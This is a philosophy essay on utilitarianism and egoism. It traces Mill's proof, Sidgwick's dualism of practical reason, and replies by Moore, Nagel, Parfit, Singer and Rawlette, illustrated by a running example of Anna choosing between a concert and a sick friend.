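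The psychological law has a different weakness. Even if Ruth wouldn't want Sam to be happy at school unless the thought of it pleased her, his happiness is what seems good to her, not her own pleasure. So if a desire is evidence that its object is good, her desire is evidence that Sam's happiness is good.

### What is left if psychological egoism is false

Neither Mill's claim that desire is evidence of what is good nor his step from each person's happiness to everyone's depends on psychological egoism. That step assumes only that people want to be happy, whatever else they may want.

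The third step does depend on a claim about everything people ultimately desire. Mill claims that each person desires only what is part of his own happiness or promotes it. Since his conclusion is that happiness is the only good, he needed only the weaker claim that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, whether their own or someone else's. Suppose the women who took Elaine's shocks ultimately wanted her suffering to stop. Psychological egoism would then be false, but the women would still have wanted somebody's happiness. By Mill's test, their desire would be direct evidence that another person's happiness is good, a conclusion he otherwise has to reach by adding up the happiness of A, B and C.

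The desires that threaten Mill's argument are those that don't aim at anyone's happiness. A man returns a book on the promised day only because he promised, and a scholar wants to know something whether or not she or anyone else will enjoy knowing it. By Mill's test, these desires are evidence that keeping promises and knowledge are good in themselves. If we can't explain them away, happiness is only "one of the ends of conduct", as Mill put it before his third step.

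That would make a practical difference. When Anna's friend had only a cold, the concert produced 10 units of happiness and the visit 9, so a utilitarian would have said Anna should go to the concert. If Anna had promised to visit, and keeping a promise is good in itself, the visit might be the better choice, though it would produce less happiness even counting the friend's disappointment.

A utilitarian could try to explain these desires away with the kind of scrutiny that Feldblyum describes. A miser who realises that money attracts him only because he used to want the things it buys may stop thinking that it is good in itself. Our desire for pleasure doesn't seem to have arisen in that way. So happiness might be the only thing that people still think good in itself after careful reflection, even if it isn't the only thing they desire. Sidgwick also thought that Mill's argument couldn't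 work, because people do desire other things, and that utilitarians needed a more indirect argument that happiness is the only ultimate good.

The same scrutiny would count against virtue, though, since Mill says that we come to love it the same way we come to love money. A utilitarian who accepted this would have to tell an honest woman that her honesty is good only for its results. Convincing her could reduce the general happiness, because Mill thought that people do the most for it when they love virtue for its own sake.

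## Why my happiness should not count for more than yours

Suppose a utilitarian convinced Anna that happiness alone, and not honesty, knowledge or anything else, is good in itself. She could still go to her concert, reasoning that happiness is what matters and that the concert will give her the most of it.

Sidgwick noticed in 1872 that many people thought utilitarians were recommending self-interest. In his essay *Pleasure and Desire* (a title Carruthers later reused), he remarked that people used "utilitarian" for someone who acts from self-interest nearly as often as for someone who aims at the general good. He therefore separated egoistic hedonism, which he associated with Epicurus, from Bentham's utilitarianism, which he called *universalistic hedonism*.

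Sidgwick could see why people confused egoistic and universalistic hedonism. Both judge acts by the pleasure they lead to, and in a reasonably well-ordered society they recommend mostly the same acts. Few people follow either view consistently, and it is much easier to move "in a sort of diagonal" between them. But Sidgwick blamed the confusion mainly on psychological hedonism. Moralists often argue from what people normally do to what they ought to do, so readers assumed that Bentham approved of the egoism he thought inevitable. Sidgwick mainly agreed with Bentham's ethics, but he wanted to separate it from the psychology because he thought the psychology was false and gave the ethics no support.

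Sidgwick gives the example of a man who has long been devoted to a friend or a cause and can't say whether he acts for its sake or because he enjoys it. Once the devotion takes away more happiness than it brings, he can ask whether the sacrifice is worth making separately from whether it will make him happier. Sidgwick thinks he can answer, "It will not repay me, but it is worth it." Mill took a similar view about a God who was not good in any sense he could understand. Though he surely didn't expect to be happier in hell, he wrote that if such a being could send him there for refusing to call it good, "to hell I will go."

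This counts against psychological hedonism. But Sidgwick admitted that such sacrifices puzzled him, because they seem in a way irrational, yet we don't condemn people for making them. He never solved this puzzle.

### From one life to everyone's

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are self-evident once we understand them. He didn't count "I ought to keep my promises" as one, because it seemed to him to need further justification. He found a better candidate in his axiom of *prudence*, which concerns a single life. It holds that a person's good on the whole includes the good of every part of her life, and that she ought not to prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later. She may reasonably discount a later pleasure if she isn't sure it will come, but not merely because it is later.

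Sidgwick then did with people what he had just done with times:

1. We can add up the goods of all individuals to get the idea of universal good, just as we add up the goods of different moments to get the idea of one person's good.
2. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", nobody's good matters more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
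3. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not just at one part of it.
4. So each of us ought to care about any other person's good as much as our own, except when it is smaller, or when we are less certain what it is or whether we can bring it about.

Sidgwick thought lines 2 and 3 were self-evident and that line 4, the principle of Rational Benevolence, followed from them. If Anna visits her sick friend, she loses 4 units of happiness and her friend gains 12. From the point of view of the universe, so to speak, it doesn't matter that the 4 units are Anna's.

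The exceptions in line 4 explain why people may look after their families and friends first, since they usually understand those people's needs and can help. Sidgwick also tested the principle on an imaginary "plain man". He thought this man would say no without hesitating if asked whether it would be morally right to seek his own happiness when doing so would certainly sacrifice another person's greater happiness and benefit nobody else.

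None of the four lines mentions happiness. Someone who thought knowledge was the only good could accept them all, and would conclude that she ought to care about other people's knowledge as much as her own. Sidgwick uses hedonism to determine what is worth promoting and the axioms to determine whose good to promote. So if utilitarianism is an unselfish doctrine, that is because of lines 2 and 3 rather than its hedonism.

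### Where the egoist can stop

Sidgwick offered the argument to egoists too, but he saw that it works only on those who claim that their own happiness is simply good, perhaps because nature designed them to seek it. Sidgwick can reply that one person's happiness can't be a more important part of universal good than another person's equal happiness. A more careful egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. He has made no claim about universal good, so the argument doesn't apply to him. The utilitarian can only show him which sanctions he faces, and this will persuade him to promote other people's happiness as a means to his own.

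Sidgwick defended the careful egoist as reasonable. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he didn't see how anyone could prove that it isn't also fundamental in deciding what each person should ultimately aim at. He added that even someone who accepts Rational Benevolence may think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness for any other end. Sidgwick took this to be the common-sense view, and he held it himself.

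Two principles seemed undeniable to Sidgwick, but they conflict in Anna's case. It is reasonable for her to do what is best for her on the whole, which means going to the concert, and also reasonable for her to do what is best for everyone, which means sitting with her friend. This is Sidgwick's *dualism of practical reason*. In *Sidgwick's Ethics*, Skelton describes it as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". In an 1877 preface, Sidgwick complained that critics had wrongly thought he was attacking two of the methods in his book to defend a third.

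Scholars disagree about what kind of conflict this is. Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, finds two readings in the text. In one, egoism and utilitarianism are rival theories of morality. In the other, which Brink thinks is Sidgwick's considered view, utilitarianism is the true theory of morality and egoism is the true theory of what it is rational for an individual to do. That reading fits the plain man, who is sure that it would be morally wrong for Anna to go to the concert but may also think she would be foolish to miss it. However, according to line 3, we should aim at the general good as *rational* beings, which makes benevolence a matter of rationality as well.

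It is also unclear how much the distinction between persons proves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, utilitarians know that Anna and her friend are different people with different memories, and this fact doesn't by itself show that Anna should favour herself. Perhaps Sidgwick meant that a person's own point of view, like the universe's, is a natural one to take and needs no special defence. But Anna also belongs to a family, a country and a species, and Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to favour any of those. If being a separate individual matters so much, it is hard to see why the universe's point of view should matter as well.

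### A world in which virtue pays

The conflict would disappear in practice if doing one's duty were always best for oneself. Sidgwick doubted that the law, public opinion and conscience could make it so, especially for utilitarians, whose morality demands more sacrifice than ordinary morality does. Public opinion may even make things worse, since a utilitarian who breaks a widely accepted rule to increase the general happiness will have her neighbours against her. She can try to improve the laws and the way people raise their children, but that won't help Anna decide what to do tonight.

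If God gave Anna 5 units of happiness in the next life for sitting with her friend, the visit would be worth 11 to her and the concert 10, and she could obey both principles at once. So Sidgwick asked whether ethics itself gives us any reason to believe in such rewards. He found it as clear as arithmetic that he ought to treat others as he thought they ought to treat him in similar circumstances. But he found no equally clear intuition that God would reward him for it, or that virtue would be rewarded in some other way. He wanted this to be true, but remarked that a large proportion of human desires end in disappointment.

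Sidgwick said that if virtue isn't always in our own interest, we shouldn't abandon morality, but we would have to give up hope of making it completely rational. Duty and self-interest would still usually agree. In the rarer cases where we can see that they don't, reason would be "divided against itself" and would give us no motive on either side, so our choice would depend on our non-rational impulses. Anna would visit her friend if she happened to feel more pity than enthusiasm for the music.

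Sidgwick left open whether that is a good enough reason to believe that virtue pays. He suggested that scientists may also rely on assumptions they can't prove because their other beliefs wouldn't fit together without them, and that if we allow this in science, it is harder to forbid it in ethics. The comparison is generous to ethics, because we rely on assumptions about nature every day and would soon notice if they failed, but nobody can check whether virtue is rewarded in the next life.

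Sidgwick spent a large part of his life researching psychic phenomena, and *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* connects this research with his work on the dualism. Most philosophers now treat his response to the dualism as a historical oddity, but evidence that people survive death would at least have shown that there was time for a reward.

### Is there any such thing as my own good?

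Moore thought that rewards were beside the point, because egoism contradicts itself. His target was the phrase "my own good":

1. Something good can belong to me, such as a pleasure, but its *goodness* can't belong to me.
2. So when I call something "my own good", I can only mean that it is good, or that it is good that I have it.
3. If it is good that I have it, everybody has as much reason to want me to have it as I do.
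4. An egoist says that each person's happiness is the only thing that person should ultimately aim at, so he must think that each person's happiness is the only good thing there is.
5. But there are many people, and their happinesses can't each be the only good thing.

Moore called this "an absolute contradiction", and he thought God could not remove it by arranging for the same acts to make everyone happy, because a contradiction remains one whatever the facts are.

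Sidgwick's egoist doesn't have to accept line 4, because he says what each person *ought to do*, not what is good absolutely. A person can pursue both their own happiness and everyone's when the same act best serves both, just as a traveler can take both the cheapest train and the fastest when they are the same train. Sidgwick's God would make the two aims always coincide through rewards and punishments.

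The egoist can also reject line 2 by saying that some goodness is relative to a person. A shop can be near to me and far from you without being near or far absolutely. In the same way, my happiness might be good *for me* and give me a reason to pursue it without giving you one. Moore replied that "good for me" either means good absolutely or fails to show that I have a reason to pursue it. But his argument assumes that any real reason must come from absolute goodness, which the egoist denies.

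C. D. Broad pointed out that even an egoist who accepts absolute goodness can be consistent. She can say that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, but that each person should be concerned with her own. This way of thinking isn't peculiarly selfish. Many people believe they should keep their own promises even if breaking one would somehow cause two strangers to keep theirs, though they don't think their own promises are more valuable.

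If Moore were right about goodness, hedonism would give Anna a reason to pursue other people's happiness as well as her own, and it would give them a reason to pursue hers. But if happiness can be good for one person in particular, or if people can have special responsibility for their own, "happiness is the only good" leaves open whose happiness Anna should pursue.

### Next year's toothache

Sidgwick had also noticed a weak point in the egoist's position. Egoists ask why they should sacrifice their happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Someone could equally ask them why they should sacrifice a pleasure today for a greater one in the future. Suppose that missing the concert costs Anna 4 units of happiness, and that either she or her friend gets 12 in return:

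| Who gets the 12 | Someone who counts only her own present happiness | Rational egoist | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, in ten years | Go to the concert | Miss it | Miss it |
| Her friend, tonight | Go to the concert | Go to the concert | Miss it |

The rational egoist has to explain why it matters so much who gets the 12 units of happiness when it doesn't matter at all when they get them. If she says that only the amount of happiness matters, she has given a reason to count her friend's happiness as well.

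The American philosopher Thomas Nagel based an argument on this parallel in 1970. If I will need money for rent next year, I have a reason to save now, because next year will be just as real as this one. Reasons are in that sense *timeless*. Someone who ignores her future needs lives as if only the present were real. Nagel thought that someone who ignores other people's needs makes a similar mistake by treating herself as the only real person. He argued that if we fully accept that each of us is one person among many, we should see our reasons as *impersonal*, so that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

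An egoist can agree that other people are as real as she is, and that her friend has as much reason to relieve his headache as she has to relieve hers. She denies only that his reason is also a reason for her, and it isn't obvious that she treats him as less real by denying this.

Nagel later gave a simpler argument, which Stuart Rachels has defended. When I have a toothache, I seem to have a reason to stop it because of how it feels. The fact that it is *mine* doesn't seem to add to that reason. Your toothache feels much the same, so I have a reason to stop it too.

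This is more persuasive, but it has a gap. Suppose the kitchen smells terrible. The smell makes the kitchen worth leaving, whoever is in there, yet only the people in the kitchen have a reason to leave. Pain could likewise give a reason only to the person in pain. Many of us will feel that we do have some reason to open the kitchen window for the others, but an egoist will say that we need to defend this feeling.

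If the argument works, hedonists should care about other people's suffering. It is harder to argue that they should care about other people's pleasure, since few people feel much urgency about making a contented stranger slightly happier. The argument also doesn't show that Anna's reason to relieve her friend's headache is as strong as her reason to relieve her own, which a utilitarian needs to show.

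### Am I the same person who will be old?

An egoist would naturally answer the table by saying that Anna will still be Anna in ten years, while her friend will never be Anna. The British philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this answer in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked what makes it reasonable to care specially about one's own future.

Suppose surgeons move half of Anna's brain into another body and destroy her old body. The person who wakes up has her memories, character and goals, and it seems reasonable for Anna to care about that person as she cares about herself. Now suppose they put one half of her brain into Beth and the other into Cath. Both wake up with all of these, and it seems reasonable for Anna to care about each of them in the same way. But Beth and Cath are two people who will lead different lives, so they can't both *be*Anna. The psychological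 connections must therefore have justified her concern all along, not the fact that someone was going to be her.

These connections come in degrees. Anna may have few of them with herself at eighty and many with people she knows now. If these connections are what matters, she has less reason than the egoist thinks to favour her distant future, and some reason to care specially about certain other people.

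An egoist can answer that direct connections aren't necessary. At eighty, Anna may not remember being thirty, but she will remember being sixty, when she still remembered being thirty. A chain of overlapping memories might justify special concern, and no such chain links Anna to her friend. Parfit's defenders can reply that young people sometimes dread becoming someone they would dislike, and see no reason to make sacrifices for that person. Others do care about the old stranger they will become. Our intuitions conflict, so it is hard to see how they could settle the matter.

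Even if Parfit is right, Anna might respond by caring less about her own old age instead of more about her friend. His argument makes it harder to separate one's own happiness sharply from other people's. To get a morality of concern for others from it, we also need to believe that a happy experience gives us reasons no matter who has it.

### Would we believe in egoism anyway?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to break Sidgwick's tie by asking why rational egoism seems so obvious to us. They took the title of their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*, from Sidgwick. They argue that:

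1. Believing in rational egoism would help a creature to survive and reproduce, whether or not the belief were true.
2. So the fact that egoism seems true to us is no evidence that it is.
3. Believing that everyone's good matters equally wouldn't help a creature to reproduce.
4. So the fact that *this* seems true to us can still count as evidence.

If this worked, it would help a utilitarian a great deal. Rational Benevolence would no longer have a rival, and the reasonable thing for Anna to do would be to visit her friend.

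Sidgwick didn't think the origins of his axioms mattered much. He said nobody had ever discredited them by showing that their causes tended to make them false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on a weaker claim about egoism, that we would believe it whether or not it were true.

Line 1 is doubtful, however. Roger Crisp objects that natural selection favours people who make sacrifices for their relatives, and a rational egoist would not always do so. A parent who thinks she ought to die to save her three children will often leave more copies of her genes than one who thinks she ought to do so only if it is best for her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that looking after one's family is much closer to egoism than to utilitarianism. That is true, but similar beliefs can have quite different explanations.

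Guy Kahane raises a more awkward problem for utilitarians, who can hardly do without the belief that pain is bad. That belief would also help a creature survive whether or not it were true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that pain makes us avoid it even if we don't believe it is bad, so evolution need not have produced the belief. But people also look after themselves without believing in rational egoism, so the same answer would defend rational egoism too.

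Andes argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is also open to debunking, and that debunking arguments are in any case irrelevant to the dualism.

### Knowing from experience that pleasure is good

Sidgwick relied on intuition for the claim that everyone's good matters. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, thinks that we can observe this instead. Imagine a scientist listing every quality of conscious experience. After colours, sounds and smells, she is left with two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". On Rawlette's view, being good in itself *means* having that good quality, which we know about because we have felt pleasure.

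Moore would object that we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, which we couldn't do if "good" just meant "pleasant". Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. When we say that a torturer's pleasure isn't good, we may mean that it is terrible for everyone else that he enjoys such things, and that can be true even if his pleasure feels good to him.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that pain is bad only because we fight it. She asks why lying down would help if the badness lay in the sensation. Rawlette answers that pain has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness. Some patients on morphine still have the sensation but no longer mind it. So lying down may make a person feel less bad, even if the sensation stays the same.

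This seems a reasonable answer, but so far Anna has learned only that *her* pleasure is good. Rawlette gives three reasons for thinking that it also matters to everyone else:

- When I am in pain, it seems to me that anyone who can help me ought to, and I assume that other people's pain seems the same to them.
- The badness of pain doesn't refer to any particular person who should act. Pain gives me reasons because I can do something about it, and sometimes other people can as well.
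- There is probably no further self, beyond a web of connected experiences and beliefs, that acts now and feels the results later. So my future pains have no special tie to me that could make them reasons for me alone.

The first reason is weak. An egoist with a broken leg would also feel strongly that somebody should help him, but that feeling is better evidence of what he wants than of what others ought to do. The second shows that a pain isn't by its nature a reason for only the sufferer to act, but it isn't by its nature a reason for everyone to act either. The third depends on the argument about personal identity, which an egoist can resist if he thinks that a chain of memories is enough.

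Rawlette has a better point against an egoist who says he cares only about pain he can feel. Paul Brand worked with leprosy patients who couldn't feel injuries to their hands and feet, so he made them gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were hurting themselves. The patients often carried on anyway, although they knew they might lose a finger. When Brand's team replaced the warning with a painful signal in a part of the body that could still feel, the patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette uses the story to show that a warning has to feel bad to work, but it also shows that people can be almost as indifferent to their own future as to a stranger's. Anna can't feel next year's toothache any more than she can feel her friend's loneliness, so if she has a reason to go to the dentist, it can't be that she already feels the pain.

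If Rawlette is right, a hedonist can discover that other people's happiness matters by reflecting on her own. Hedonism would then include concern for others without a separate axiom. But the argument depends mostly on Rawlette's claim that goodness is the same wherever it occurs, and Anna can't observe that by introspection.

### How much more may I care about myself?

A shorter argument against the egoist may be the best. A. C. Ewing pointed out that a rational egoist recognises only one kind of reason, so she must say that the fact that a child will otherwise drown is, by itself, no reason to pull the child out. This won't persuade the egoist, who already believes it. But people who are undecided may be more confident that the child's danger is a reason to save her than they are of anything that could be said for rational egoism.

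Anna could agree with Ewing and still think she may give her own happiness extra weight. Parfit (2016) took a view of this kind in *Conflicting reasons*. He read Sidgwick as saying that when impartial and self-interested reasons conflict, there is no truth about which is stronger. Parfit thought there are such truths but that they are imprecise. On his view, other people's interests often decisively outweigh our own, but we also often have good enough reason to do what is better for ourselves, even though it makes things worse overall.

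This might mean, to use invented figures, that Anna can reasonably count a unit of her friend's happiness as worth anything from a tenth of a unit of her own to a whole one. Suppose she would lose 4 units by missing the concert and her friend would gain 12. Those 12 units could reasonably count for as little as 1.2 or as much as 12, so she could reasonably go to the concert or miss it. If her friend were in agony and would gain 100, his happiness would count for at least 10, which is more than the 4 she would lose, so going would be unreasonable.

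Smith, in *Desires, Values, Reasons, and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, objects that Parfit's own theory points strongly towards a view like Sidgwick's, on which there is no truth about the relative strength of self-interested and impartial reasons. Smith thinks Parfit overlooked this implication of his claim that reasons depend on the value of things, not on what we would want if we were fully informed and rational. If Smith is right, Parfit needs either a different theory of reasons or a better account of how to weigh them. But the view he was trying to avoid is hard to accept. If it were true, Anna would have no more reason to miss a concert to spare her friend a year of agony than to spare him a dull evening.

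A utilitarian will say that the range should shrink to a single figure, so that a unit of anyone's happiness always counts as one. None of these arguments quite proves this. But a hedonist who accepts even the lowest figure in the range has to stay in whenever her friend would gain more than 40 units.
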